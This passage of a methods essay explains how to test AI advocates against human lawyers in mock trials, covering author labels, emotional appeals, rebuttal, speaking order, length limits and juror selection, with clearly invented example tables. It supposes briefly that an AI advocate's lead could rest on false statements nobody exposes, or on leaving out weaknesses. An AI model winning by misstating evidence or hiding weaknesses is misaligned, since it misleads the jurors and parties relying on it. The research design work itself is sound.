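A better test independently varies who wrote the speech and who jurors think wrote it. Half the speeches come from an AI and half from human advocates. For each speech, the researchers tell randomly chosen jurors that a human wrote it and others that an AI did. The case, the opponent and the opponent's label stay the same.

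The table gives made-up results for one side's win rate.

| Who wrote the speech | Jurors told "human" | Jurors told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 66% | 58% |
| Human | 52% | 48% |

The AI's speeches win 14 percentage points more often than the human ones under the human label and 10 points more often under the AI label, so what the AI wrote raises the win rate by 12 points on average. The AI label lowers the win rate by 8 points for the AI's speeches and 4 for the human ones, or 6 on average. With honest labels, a client who switched from the human to the AI would raise their win rate from 52 to 58 percent. The contested advantage would be 6 points, because the label would cancel half of the 12-point benefit of the better speech.

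In simpler designs where every message has the same true author, as in the studies by Gallegos and colleagues and Ballot and colleagues, researchers can measure the label's effect but not the difference between AI and human writing. If every label is honest, they can't separate the two effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes research in which people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) when they didn't know the source, but preferred the CDC's when they did. They may have preferred them because they trusted the CDC as a health agency, not because they trusted humans more than AI in general.

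In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, 275 mock jurors watched a staged medical malpractice trial with an expert on each side. The researchers randomly chose which expert, if either, to present as "blinded", meaning that the expert had reviewed the case without knowing which side had requested the review. The same random labeling would work for advocates. Mixing AI and human speakers may change how people react, so some juries should hear that both advocates are AI systems, and others that only one is.

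Jurors should receive every speech in the same form, either as text or in the same voice. If a lawyer speaks in person and a computer voice reads the AI's words, the difference in voice could determine the result. Using the same form removes delivery, which is part of a lawyer's skill, so the result applies only to the speech as written. To include delivery, researchers can add a group of jurors who watch the lawyers perform their own speeches. Researchers should also ask every author to leave out personal experience, since a phrase like "in my twenty years of practice" would reveal who wrote the speech.

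Jurors may still recognize AI speeches when the author is hidden. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams rated debates without being told who had produced them. For resemblance to human debate, they gave the human debates 6.42 out of 7 and those by GPT-5.4, the closest AI, 5.09. Researchers should ask jurors at the end who they think wrote each speech. They should still compare the groups as originally assigned, because removing jurors who realized a label was false would make the groups less comparable.

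To measure how a rebuttal changes an advocate's credibility, researchers can have some jurors rate the advocate just before the rebuttal and others just after it. Using different jurors keeps the first rating from influencing the second. Researchers can also adapt the method of Tenney and colleagues by putting the same minor mistake in the AI and human speeches, writing a confident and a cautious version of each, and having the opponent expose the mistake to only half of the juries. If the confident version wins more often only when the mistake isn't exposed, its advantage depends on nobody checking the speech. The opponent could also expose the mistake by cross-examining a witness, but a short written rebuttal is easier to keep identical across juries.

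## Measuring the effect of emotional appeals

Suppose the leak in the roofing case ruined a child's bedroom. The homeowner's lawyer could mention this in one sentence, or describe the room for five minutes until the jurors are angry. If the angry jurors side with the homeowner more often, there are two likely explanations.

Anger can change how jurors weigh the other evidence. They might find the photographs of the gap more convincing and give less thought to the date of the storm. Jurors can also treat their anger as evidence of blame, which psychologists call affect-as-information. A juror who feels angry while thinking about the roofer might conclude that the roofer must have done something wrong, even if the anger hasn't changed how the juror weighs the other evidence. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025), a review of research on gruesome evidence,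 describes both effects.

Neither route always leads to a mistake. Bandes and Salerno (2015) note that an emotional response to evidence is not necessarily a prejudiced one. A juror who is upset about the bedroom may simply have understood how bad the damage was. The severity of the damage is relevant to how much the roofer should pay if he is liable, but not to whether he left the gap. US federal judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Similarly, researchers can't call an emotional effect an error until they have said which question the jurors are answering.

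### Gruesome photographs

Much of the research on emotion and verdicts uses photographs of injuries. *Seeing red* (Salerno, 2017) reports two experiments with 193 and 354 mock jurors in a murder case. The jurors saw gruesome photographs in colour, the same photographs in black and white, or no gruesome photographs. Those who saw the colour photographs were 2.5 times more likely to convict than those who only heard the injuries described, according to ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). The black-and-white photographs made no difference.

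News reports often use "times more likely" for a ratio of odds. If this figure is one, the photographs would raise a conviction rate of 40 percent to about 63 percent, not to 100 percent.

The second experiment also varied the strength of the defence case. A strong defence normally lowered the conviction rate, but it made much less difference to jurors who had seen the colour photographs. This suggests that the photographs affected how jurors weighed the evidence.

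Salerno and Phalen (2020), in *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, looked for the same effect in a civil case. Their 211 participants read about a driver who lost a leg when a guardrail pierced his car. Both sides agreed on how he had lost it, so a photograph of the severed leg did not help show whether the manufacturer had knowingly sold an unsafe part. Participants who saw the photograph felt more disgust than those who only read about the injury. The more disgust participants felt, the more they agreed with the driver's arguments on unrelated points, the less they agreed with the manufacturer's, and the more likely they were to find the manufacturer liable. Black-and-white photographs had the same effect as colour ones this time. The photograph did not change the damages participants awarded, even though the injury was most relevant to that decision.

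Participants who reported feeling more anger, sadness, fear or sympathy were also more likely to side with the driver, even though the photograph had not significantly increased any of these feelings. As with credibility ratings, the verdict may have influenced the reported feelings rather than the reverse, especially since participants appear to have answered the questions about feelings and arguments after giving their verdict.

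In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006), 102 Australian students judged a murder case with gruesome photographs, neutral photographs or none. Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007) reports that only 8.8 percent of those who saw no photographs convicted, which would be 3 people out of 34. The conviction rate was significantly higher with photographs, whether gruesome or neutral, so some of the effect must come from having a photograph at all, perhaps because it makes the prosecution's case look better documented. Students who saw gruesome photographs were also angrier at the defendant, and this anger statistically accounted for the extra weight they gave the prosecution's evidence.

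Grady and colleagues combined the results of such experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis. As van Doorn and colleagues report, gruesome photographs led to more guilty verdicts than neutral ones, but the effect was small, and it was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs. The comparison with neutral photographs better measures the effect of emotion, so the dramatic figures in news stories probably overstate it.

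Studies also disagree about which emotion is responsible. Van Doorn and colleagues found nine experiments that tested this. Disgust helped explain the effect on verdicts in three of the six that measured it, while some form of anger did so in two of eight, sadness in two of six and fear in one of six. The reviewers put more weight on the positive results for disgust, mainly because those studies had more representative samples. Many of the negative results may be due to small samples, since only Salerno's two experiments clearly had at least 50 people in each group.

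### Victim impact statements

In a victim impact statement, a victim or relative tells the court what the crime has done to them. In US death penalty cases, juries can hear these statements when deciding the sentence of a convicted defendant. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), partly because the statements inform the jury about the harm the crime caused. The dissenting justices thought the statements would lead jurors to choose death out of emotion.

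Paternoster and Deise (2011), in *Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, tested this by showing a video of a real sentencing hearing to people eligible to serve on a capital jury. Deise and Paternoster (2013), in *More Than a "Quick Glimpse of the Life"*, give the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The 135 participants came from a city's jury list and watched about three and a half hours of the hearing. For 73 of them, this included 15 to 20 minutes of testimony from the victim's sister, which the researchers cut for the other 62. About 62 percent of those who saw the sister testify would have voted for death, compared with 17 percent of the others. Those who saw her were also far more likely to feel angry (85 against 24 percent) and vengeful (77 against 22 percent). Sympathy and empathy for the victim accounted for part of the effect on the sentence.

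The 45-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But most similar experiments have found no effect. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarises a review by Kunst and colleagues in which 7 of 24 death penalty experiments found that the statements led to more death sentences and the other 17 found no effect. Small studies can miss modest effects, but even a study with 30 people in each group would probably detect a 45-point difference.

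The order of the questions may have increased the difference. Participants spent about 45 minutes on a questionnaire. It asked about their emotions and whether they had imagined themselves in the family's situation, and only then asked what sentence they would choose. Both groups answered the same questions, but only one had the sister's testimony to recall.

The type of emotion may also matter. *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements* found that angry statements, but not sad ones, led to more death sentences. People who heard the angry statement also rated the mitigating evidence, which favours a lighter sentence, as less important to their decision. An evaluation that treats all emotional appeals alike could miss such a difference.

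### Why telling jurors to ignore emotion may not work

When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not effectively eliminate the effect.

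Telling jurors to disregard evidence can backfire. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, describe a 1950s experiment at the University of Chicago in which mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. The jurors awarded more money when the judge told them to ignore the insurance than when nobody objected to the evidence.

Sandberg and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to test instructions. They gave 624 people a murder case about a shooting in a bar fight, and some of them learned about an old conviction that the jury should not have heard. People told to disregard it convicted about as often as those who heard no objection, but so did people who never learned of it, so there was no detectable effect for the instruction to remove. A package of four measures, which included explaining why the conviction was a poor guide and asking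 jurors to commit in advance to disregarding such evidence, did better than the instruction alone. However, this difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction, and the overall comparison of the four groups was not significant.

Most of this research is about facts, such as a previous conviction, which jurors can at least identify when told to ignore them. A feeling such as anger may be harder to set aside, because jurors have to work out how far it has already changed their view of the other evidence. Van Doorn and colleagues doubt that people can do this at all. Deise and Paternoster leave open whether a judge's instructions could reduce the effect of testimony from a victim's relatives.

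Researchers should therefore not assume that telling jurors to "decide on the evidence, not on emotion" stops emotional appeals from affecting verdicts. They can test the instruction by first confirming that the appeal changes verdicts without it, then giving the instruction to only half the jurors. Some of the jurors who receive it should hear an unemotional speech, to check whether the instruction makes them discount harm that they ought to consider.

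The opponent may be able to do more than the judge to counter damaging information. Sandberg and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which jurors who were made suspicious of why someone had released such information reached verdicts close to those of jurors who had never heard it. In one of the studies, the defence lawyer raised this suspicion by questioning the prosecutor's motives, which a judge could not do because judges have to appear impartial.

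### Changing the emotion but not the facts

To isolate the effect of emotion, researchers need two versions of the same speech, one plain and one emotional. In the plain version, the homeowner's advocate might say, "Water dripped onto the bed of the owner's four-year-old daughter, and she slept on the sofa for three weeks." In the emotional version, the advocate might say, "Imagine being four and hearing water drip onto your own bed. For three weeks, this little girl had nowhere to sleep but the sofa."

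Researchers can easily add facts by accident when they write the emotional version. If only that version gave the girl's age, jurors might react to the age instead of the wording. Readers who won't serve as jurors can list the facts in each version, and the researchers can revise the speeches until the lists match. The two versions should also be about the same length. Other readers can check that the emotional version is more moving. In one experiment that van Doorn and colleagues reviewed, participants did not find the supposedly gruesome evidence particularly gruesome.

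The experiment should test emotional appeals from each side. The studies above mostly tested emotion that helped a prosecutor or an injured plaintiff, so they can't show whether it helps a defendant as much. The roofer's lawyer might describe a small family business that could close if it loses the case. Some juries would hear two plain speeches, some an emotional speech from one side only, and others emotional speeches from both.

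The opponent also needs a chance to answer. In half of the trials with an emotional speech, the roofer's lawyer could reply that the bedroom would look the same whether the storm or the roofer had caused the leak. In the other half, the lawyer would use the same number of words to discuss something else. A reply may not help, because an advocate who dismisses a child's ruined bedroom might seem callous. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the Supreme Court worried that defendants would find victim impact evidence very difficult to rebut, and Deise and Paternoster argue that defendants dare not cross-examine grieving relatives.

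Researchers should measure emotion and verdicts in different people. After the speeches, one randomly chosen group rates how angry, disgusted, sad, afraid and sympathetic it feels, and another gives only a verdict. This prevents the emotion questions from influencing the verdict, and the verdict from influencing the reported emotions. Researchers then can't check whether the angriest jurors were the ones who changed their minds, but that correlation would be hard to interpret anyway. A third group could rate arguments unrelated to the appeal, as Salerno and Phalen's participants did, but without giving a verdict first. If the emotional speech changes those ratings, it has affected how jurors weigh the evidence.

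To find out how much an AI's advantage depends on emotion, researchers need emotional and plain speeches from both the AI and the human advocates. If the AI's advantage in win rate is 12 points with emotional speeches and 9 with plain ones, most of it doesn't depend on emotion. Researchers should also test speeches that the advocates write freely, because an advocate who is good at emotional appeals may rarely choose to make them. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' study, models were more persuasive with facts than with storytelling, so an AI that is free to choose might rely on facts.

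### A shift towards one side or a loss of accuracy

An emotional speech can help the side that uses it without making jurors much worse at telling good cases from bad ones. It can also make their judgments less accurate without helping either side. Researchers can tell these effects apart by using cases with known answers and asking a question that doesn't depend on how much harm was done, such as who caused a leak.

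Suppose the plaintiff is right in half the cases. The table gives invented results for a plain speech by the plaintiff and for three possible effects of an emotional one. The defendant's speech is always plain.

| Plaintiff's speech | Plaintiff wins when right | Plaintiff wins when wrong | Plaintiff wins overall | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Emotional, shift only | 82% | 46% | 64% | 68% |
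| Emotional, loss of accuracy only | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Emotional, both effects | 74% | 54% | 64% | 60% |

A researcher who looked only at the plaintiff's overall win rate would see no difference between the second and fourth rows and would miss the effect in the third.

On the log-odds scale, the shift is the plaintiff's average change across the two kinds of case. It is about 0.7 in the second row. The truth advantage is half the gap between the plaintiff's log odds when right and when wrong. It starts at about 0.85 and hardly changes in the second row, but falls to about 0.4 in the third and fourth.

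Correct verdicts still drop from 70 to 68 percent in the second row, because the jurors started out evenly balanced and the shift pushes them towards the plaintiff. If they had started out too sceptical of plaintiffs, the same shift could have increased correct verdicts. The truth advantage is therefore a better measure of whether emotion has made jurors less able to tell who is right.

The distinction between a shift in verdicts and a loss of accuracy matters more when both advocates make emotional appeals. Equal shifts in opposite directions would cancel out, but a loss of accuracy would remain. Having the advocates swap sides could also hide that loss, because averaging over the two sides measures which advocate wins more often, not how often the right side wins.

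### From photographs to text

Most evaluations of AI advocates use text, while the strongest results above come from photographs and video. The evidence on written descriptions is mixed. In *The Influence of Gruesome Verbal Evidence on Mock Juror Verdicts* (2004), 34.4 percent of mock jurors who received gruesome evidence voted to convict, compared with 13.9 percent of those who did not. But when Bright and Goodman-Delahunty varied the gruesomeness of verbal evidence in 2006, they found no effect on emotions or convictions. Their 2006 experiment was the only one in van Doorn and colleagues' review to compare written descriptions directly with photographs.

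A gruesome photograph is part of the evidence, and a grieving sister is describing her own loss, but jurors may also discount an emotional speech from an advocate, whose job is to persuade them. An emotional speech in text could therefore have a much smaller effect than those found in these studies. If an evaluation finds no effect in text, that won't show that an AI advocate would be equally harmless if it could speak in a human-sounding voice or show images.

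## Testing rebuttal, speaking order and length

The main thing a trial adds to a conversation is the opponent's reply. To measure its effect, researchers need four groups of trials, in which either an AI or a human argues for one side and the opponent either replies or does not. The table gives invented win rates for the homeowner in the roofing case.

| Homeowner's advocate | Roofer's lawyer doesn't reply | Roofer's lawyer replies |
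|---|---|---|
| AI | 67% | 54% |
| Human | 55% | 49% |
| AI's lead | 12 points | 5 points |

The reply lowers the AI's result by 13 points and the human's by 6, so the AI's lead shrinks by 7 points. The lead also falls on the log-odds scale, from about 0.51 to 0.20, so the drop isn't just a result of using percentages.

The lawyer who doesn't reply still has to argue for the roofer. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of answering the homeowner's advocate from the effect of hearing a second side. In the no-reply trials, the lawyer could give a speech written before seeing the homeowner's, then use the words set aside for the reply to say more about the roofer's own case. Researchers could also add trials with no opponent. If the AI led by 15 points in those trials, an opposing speech would reduce its lead by 3 points and a reply would reduce it by another 7.

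The opposing lawyer has to write a new reply to each speech, since a reply to the human's argument may not address the AI's. Some lawyers are better at rebuttal than others, so each should answer both AI and human speeches. They shouldn't know which speeches are the AI's, or they might look harder for mistakes in those.

### Who should play the opponent

The 7 points depend on who replies. If the AI's mistakes are subtle, a trainee might miss them all and leave the lead at 12 points, while an experienced trial lawyer might find enough to erase it. A strong opponent could also hurt the human advocate as much as the AI, so that both win less often and the lead stays the same. Researchers should use opponents of at least two skill levels and report the AI's lead against each. They should rank the opponents by their results against other humans, because ranking them by their results against the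 AI would make the AI appear to struggle against "skilled" opponents by definition.

The opponent should be an AI if researchers want to know what will happen once both sides have AI advocates, because the advantage of using an AI over hiring a human could then be larger or smaller than it is now. An AI opponent also suits research on debate as a method of oversight.

AI opponents are also cheap and can answer thousands of speeches under the same instructions. But an opponent that uses the same model as the advocate may miss the advocate's mistakes, which would make rebuttal look weaker than it is. Researchers who use an AI opponent only to save money should choose a different model and compare a sample of its replies with human lawyers' replies.

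### Better judgment or general doubt

An opponent's reply can reduce an advocate's win rate in two ways. Jurors may get better at telling strong evidence from weak, which jury researchers call sensitisation, or they may become more sceptical of everything they hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court assumed that cross-examination and contrary evidence would protect jurors from bad science. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera reviews three decades of research on whether these safeguards work.

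In a 2008 experiment, Lora Levett and Kovera gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence called a scientific expert whose research was either sound or flawed. Depending on the version, the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, regardless of the quality of the defence expert's research or the content of the opposing testimony. The opposing expert therefore did not make jurors more sensitive to flaws in the research. Kovera explains that the opposing testimony made them doubt both experts.

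When jurors doubted both experts, the defence lost ground, perhaps because it depended more on its expert. An AI advocate whose case rests on technical argument could lose in the same way, even if the argument is correct.

Researchers can tell which effect a reply has by testing a sound and a flawed version of each speech. Suppose that without a reply, the AI wins 70 percent of the time with the sound version and 60 percent with the flawed one. If the reply lowers these figures to 66 and 42 percent, jurors have become better at spotting the flaw. If it lowers them to 58 and 48 percent, jurors have only become more sceptical. The average win rate is almost the same in both cases (54 and 53 percent), so the basic experiment wouldn't show the difference.

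Whether cross-examination helps jurors notice flawed scientific evidence seems to depend on the kind of flaw. Austin and Kovera found in 2015 that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, a comparison group that didn't receive the treatment. But a later experiment by Chorn and Kovera with 192 mock jurors, described in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, found no such benefit when the flaws involved an intelligence test. In one version, the psychologist admitted under cross-examination that her results could be biased because she had tested only children whom school officials thought might need remedial classes. Jurors still didn't judge the quality of the testing any better. Chorn and Kovera suggest that ordinary people may be more familiar with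 missing control groups than with the other flaws.

The way an opponent explains a flaw may matter too. Kovera reports one exception to the finding that opposing experts only create doubt. In a 2015 experiment she ran with Jones, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain a study's flaws to jurors and show why they undermined its conclusions. A text-only evaluation could therefore underestimate the effect of a good reply.

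Cross-examination can lower a witness's credibility without making jurors better judges. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019), jurors at a county courthouse found a forensic dentist less credible when lawyers questioned him about his subjective judgments and about information that might have biased him. That reaction is sensible if the information did bias him, but cross-examination would be less useful if it lowered a careful expert's credibility just as much.

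Researchers testing AI advocates should plant several kinds of mistake in the flawed speeches. An opponent can easily expose a wrong date, because the jury can look at the document, but a misuse of statistics is harder to expose. If replies work against mistakes like wrong dates but not against statistical ones, an AI that mostly makes statistical mistakes will keep its lead whoever the opponent is.

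### When competing experts lead people to the right answer

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) replaced the trial with maths questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, so that the correct answers were known. Participants had a minute to choose between two answers to each question. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for leaving it blank.

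Before each question, the researchers picked two other participants as experts and showed them the right answer. One expert earned money for every participant who got the question right, and the other for every participant who got it wrong. Participants knew this but didn't know which expert was which. In the simplest version, each expert just named an answer. In others, the experts could also give reasons and respond to each other up to three times, paid a penalty for lying, or knew that the experimenter would replace any false statement with the right answer.

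The table shows the researchers' estimates of average earnings per question, in cents. Someone who answered everything correctly would earn 50.

| What participants heard | Lower maths scores | Higher maths scores | Easy questions | Difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two answers, no reasons | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Two answers with reasons and replies | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
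| Two answers, $1 penalty for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Two answers, all checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |

Competition alone did little for most participants. Boudreau and McCubbins's earlier analysis of these experiments, *Nothing But the Truth?* (2008), found that competition helped the 324 participants only when both experts named the right answer. Otherwise, participants earned about as much as people who worked alone. Advocates never agree on the verdict, so simply hearing two opposite conclusions is unlikely to help a jury.

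In the 2008 analysis, participants who read the experts' exchange of reasons earned about 13 cents more per question than people who worked alone, even though the experts in that version always disagreed. But on difficult questions, they earned no more than participants who heard two answers without reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too hard to follow or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. The comparison is slightly biased against reasons, because the experts sometimes agreed in the version without them. Still, the overall gain was far below the 36 cents that participants earned when lying cost the experts a dollar.

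Boudreau and McCubbins also conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between participants with lower and higher maths scores, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. It is safer to say that reasons helped both groups by similar amounts. The remaining difference was 7 cents, the same as when participants worked alone. When the experts had to pay a dollar to give a reason, the difference was 11 cents, compared with 12 when they gave no reasons. The margins of error were wide, so a gap of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

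The experiment doesn't show whether the replies helped. In every version where the experts gave reasons, they could also respond to each other, so the benefit might have come entirely from their first explanations. An evaluation of AI advocates therefore needs trials in which both sides give full arguments but neither answers the other.

In court, lawyers who misstate the evidence can lose their reputation or face sanctions, but a language model has no career to protect. Researchers could have a neutral person check each speech against the case file and strike out false statements before jurors read it. If the AI's lead shrinks, some of that lead depended on false statements that the opponent had failed to expose.

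### Admitting a weakness first

An advocate can reduce the harm done by damaging information by disclosing it before the opponent does, a tactic psychologists call stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested this tactic in two simulated trials. In the first, 257 students read or heard a criminal assault case. Some never learned of damaging evidence about the defendant, some learned of it from the prosecutor, and others learned of it first from the defence lawyer and then again from the prosecutor. In the second, 148 students heard a civil negligence case in which either the opposing lawyer or the plaintiff's main witness revealed damaging information about that witness. In both trials, the information did significantly less harm when the affected side disclosed it first.

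The researchers' analysis suggested that disclosure worked by making the speaker more credible, though the verdicts may also have influenced the credibility ratings. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* offers another explanation, that mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. In that research, disclosure worked even when the advocate did not play down the weakness, but it stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the advocate had used this tactic on them.

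In the roofing case, the homeowner's lawyer might say at the start that the photographs date from the week after a storm, then explain why the gap looks older. Whether this helps depends on how likely the roofer's lawyer is to mention the storm. Suppose the homeowner wins 60 percent of the time if nobody mentions it, 40 percent if only the roofer's lawyer does, and 50 percent if the homeowner's lawyer admits it first. Admitting it first then helps only if the roofer's lawyer would otherwise have brought it up more than half the time.

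A one-sided test can't reward an advocate for making this judgment well, because nobody else will mention the storm. Developers who train or select a model for success in one-sided conversations may end up with one that leaves out weaknesses, which would do badly against a prepared opponent. In a contested evaluation, researchers should record which weaknesses each advocate disclosed and which the opponent raised. They could also ask AI and human advocates to write a second version of their speech that admits the main weakness, and compare how much less persuasive each version becomes after a reply.

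### Who speaks last

Speaking last may help because jurors may remember the last speech better (a recency effect) and because the other side can't answer it. Researchers can separate these two effects by having both advocates write their speeches without seeing each other's, then varying the order in which jurors read them. Any advantage for the second speech must then come from its position.

Jury researchers disagree about whether it is better to speak first or last. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker claimed that recency effects, in which later evidence has more influence, were pervasive in criminal trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure well enough. In an experiment that kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony,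 Pennington found a primacy effect, in which earlier evidence has more influence.

A more recent experiment also suggests that jurors give more weight to what they hear last. According to Temple Law's *Brain Lessons*, 32 percent of mock jurors convicted when they saw the evidence of guilt first and the evidence of innocence last, compared with 40 percent when the order was balanced. Asking jurors for an opinion halfway through made no difference, although the researchers had expected those who gave one to stick to it. The 8-point difference is as large as many plausible estimates of an AI's advantage, so if the AI always speaks last, evaluators could mistake the effect of speaking order for an AI advantage.

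Litigants can also have strategic reasons to prefer going second. *The order of presentation in trials* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2022) analyses a mathematical model in which witnesses can't lie and both sides can call any of them. It shows that a litigant may prefer to present evidence second but never prefers to present it first. The model doesn't include memory effects, so this result would hold even if jurors gave evidence the same weight whenever they heard it.

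*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats for debates between AI systems. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters write each turn having seen only the previous rounds. In a sequential debate, the second debater also sees what the first has just written, so it gets one more chance to attack and has the last word. Four models debated 145 questions of opinion and morality in both formats, with three turns each and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

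In the sequential debates, the second debater won more than half the time in every pairing of models. In five of the six pairings, the margin was too large to attribute to chance. With 290 debates per pairing, a margin that large means the second debater won at least 56 percent of them.

Some of this advantage probably came from how sides were chosen rather than from speaking order. Before each sequential debate, the first debater chose which side to argue after reading a description of a judge whose views were designed to conflict with the debater's own. The models often chose the described judge's side over their own. But the real judge model had no such views and was instructed to be objective. In both formats, it picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whoever was arguing. If its opinions resembled the debaters' original ones, the first debater would often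 have chosen the side that was going to lose. Assigning sides at random would have avoided this.

The format also affected how some debaters compared with each other. OpenAI's o3 was clearly the best in both formats, but the ratings imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 58 percent of the time in simultaneous debates and only 49 percent in sequential ones. Carro and colleagues don't report how uncertain this difference is, but it suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a lead in one format will carry over to the other.

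An evaluation should use the format of the setting it is meant to represent. Courts usually hear the parties in turn, so the sequential format suits most trials. The two sides in a written dispute may have to file at the same time, which is closer to a simultaneous debate. In either format, language models acting as judges can reach different verdicts when the order of the parties changes, so researchers need to vary the order for them as well.

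Swapping sides does not separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the case. If the homeowner's advocate always speaks first, an AI that swaps sides will speak first half the time, and its average lead will be fair. But suppose it adds 3 points when it argues for the homeowner and 11 when it argues for the roofer. It could be making good use of speaking last, or the roofer's case could suit it better. To find out, the researchers need some trials in which the roofer's advocate speaks first, even if no court would use that order.

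### The order of the evidence within a speech

Advocates can also choose how to arrange the evidence. In a trial, jurors hear it witness by witness, so they may learn about the repair from one person, the storm from another and the leak from a third. An advocate can present these events in the order they happened.

*Persuading a Jury* (sali97, 2016), a set of student revision notes, reports that the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie played 130 paid students a recording of a trial based on a real case, with the evidence arranged either as a story or by witness. Story order influenced verdicts significantly more than witness order, and more of the students who heard the story order were highly confident in their decision.

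This is consistent with the finding that models persuade better with facts than with storytelling, because the two versions differed only in how they arranged the case's evidence. It does mean the case file could favour one side before the advocates begin. If the file sets out the homeowner's version as a continuous story and the roofer's as scattered statements, the homeowner's advocate has less arranging to do. Researchers should give advocates the evidence in a neutral order, such as by document number, and let them arrange it themselves.

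They could then test how much of the AI's lead comes from the way it organises the evidence. An editor could rearrange both the AI's and the human's speeches by witness, changing as few words as possible. If the AI led by 10 points with the original speeches and 6 with the rearranged ones, about 4 points would be due to organisation.

### How much each side can say

A claim often takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose an advocate needs 20 words to make a claim and the opponent needs 60 to answer it. With 600 words each, the advocate can make 30 claims and the opponent can answer only 10 of them. Cutting both limits to 300 words would give jurors less to read, but the opponent could still answer only a third of the claims, 5 out of 15.

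A human advocate with the same 600 words might make only 10 claims and explain each in more detail, so the opponent could answer them all. Part of an AI's lead could therefore come from claims that its opponent had no room to answer, even with equal word limits.

Unanswered claims may not matter much, because a sensible opponent will answer the most damaging ones. Researchers can test this by giving the opponent 600 words in some trials and 1,800 in others. If the AI's lead over the human falls from 9 points to 4 with the longer reply, part of that lead came from claims the opponent had no room to answer in 600 words. If the lead stays at 9, it probably didn't come from the number of claims the AI made.

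There are three obvious ways to limit the advocates, and each suits a different real use.

| Limit | Closest real use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal words | Written briefs with a page or word limit | Ignores how quickly an AI can write |
| Equal time | Spoken hearings | In typed exchanges, lets an AI write far more than a human |
| No limit | Disputes by email or online form | Decision-makers may skim or stop reading |

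Giving both sides the same number of words is the best choice for comparing the quality of their arguments. Carro and colleagues asked their debaters to stay within about 200 words per turn. Models do not always follow such instructions, so researchers should count the words and require a rewrite of any speech that is too long. They should also limit the human advocates' preparation time to what a client would realistically pay for, and report how much they allowed.

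Giving both sides equal time roughly equalizes the length of their arguments in speech, but not in writing. At 150 words a minute, a ten-minute speech contains about 1,500 words whether a person or a synthetic voice delivers it. In ten minutes of typing, a person might write 400 words and an AI many thousands. This is why the AI systems' lead over coached debaters could disappear when Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed. For a spoken hearing, researchers should limit speaking time and preparation time separately, because an AI's ability to draft an answer in seconds will help it most when the opponent raises something unexpected.

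Without a length limit, the decision-maker's patience determines how much they read. An AI might submit 40 pages to a busy arbitrator who reads only the first five. Researchers should record how long decision-makers spend on each side's argument and how much of it they read. They shouldn't require participants to read everything before deciding unless the real decision-maker would have to.

Researchers should report results under at least two of these conditions, one with equal word counts and one that matches the intended use. Suppose an AI leads a human advocate by 3 points with equal word counts and by 9 with no limit. A client whose court enforces page limits should expect to gain about 3 points by choosing the AI. The operator of an online dispute service could use the same results to decide whether to introduce a word limit, which would remove about two-thirds of the advantage a party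 gains by using AI against a human opponent.

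## Choosing who decides: individuals, juries or language models

An AI's advantage over a human advocate depends partly on who is listening. Researchers have to decide who takes part, whether those people discuss the case before voting, what to ask them, and whether a language model can replace them.

### Students, written summaries and imaginary stakes

Students are cheap to recruit, and much jury research relies on them. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) counted 113 jury simulations in the first 20 years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior*. About 65 percent used students, a share that had grown over time, and 55 percent presented the trial in writing.

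Bornstein also collected 26 studies that had presented the same case to students and to other adults. The two groups' verdicts differed in only five of them. In those five, students were usually more lenient towards criminal defendants or more generous to people who sued.

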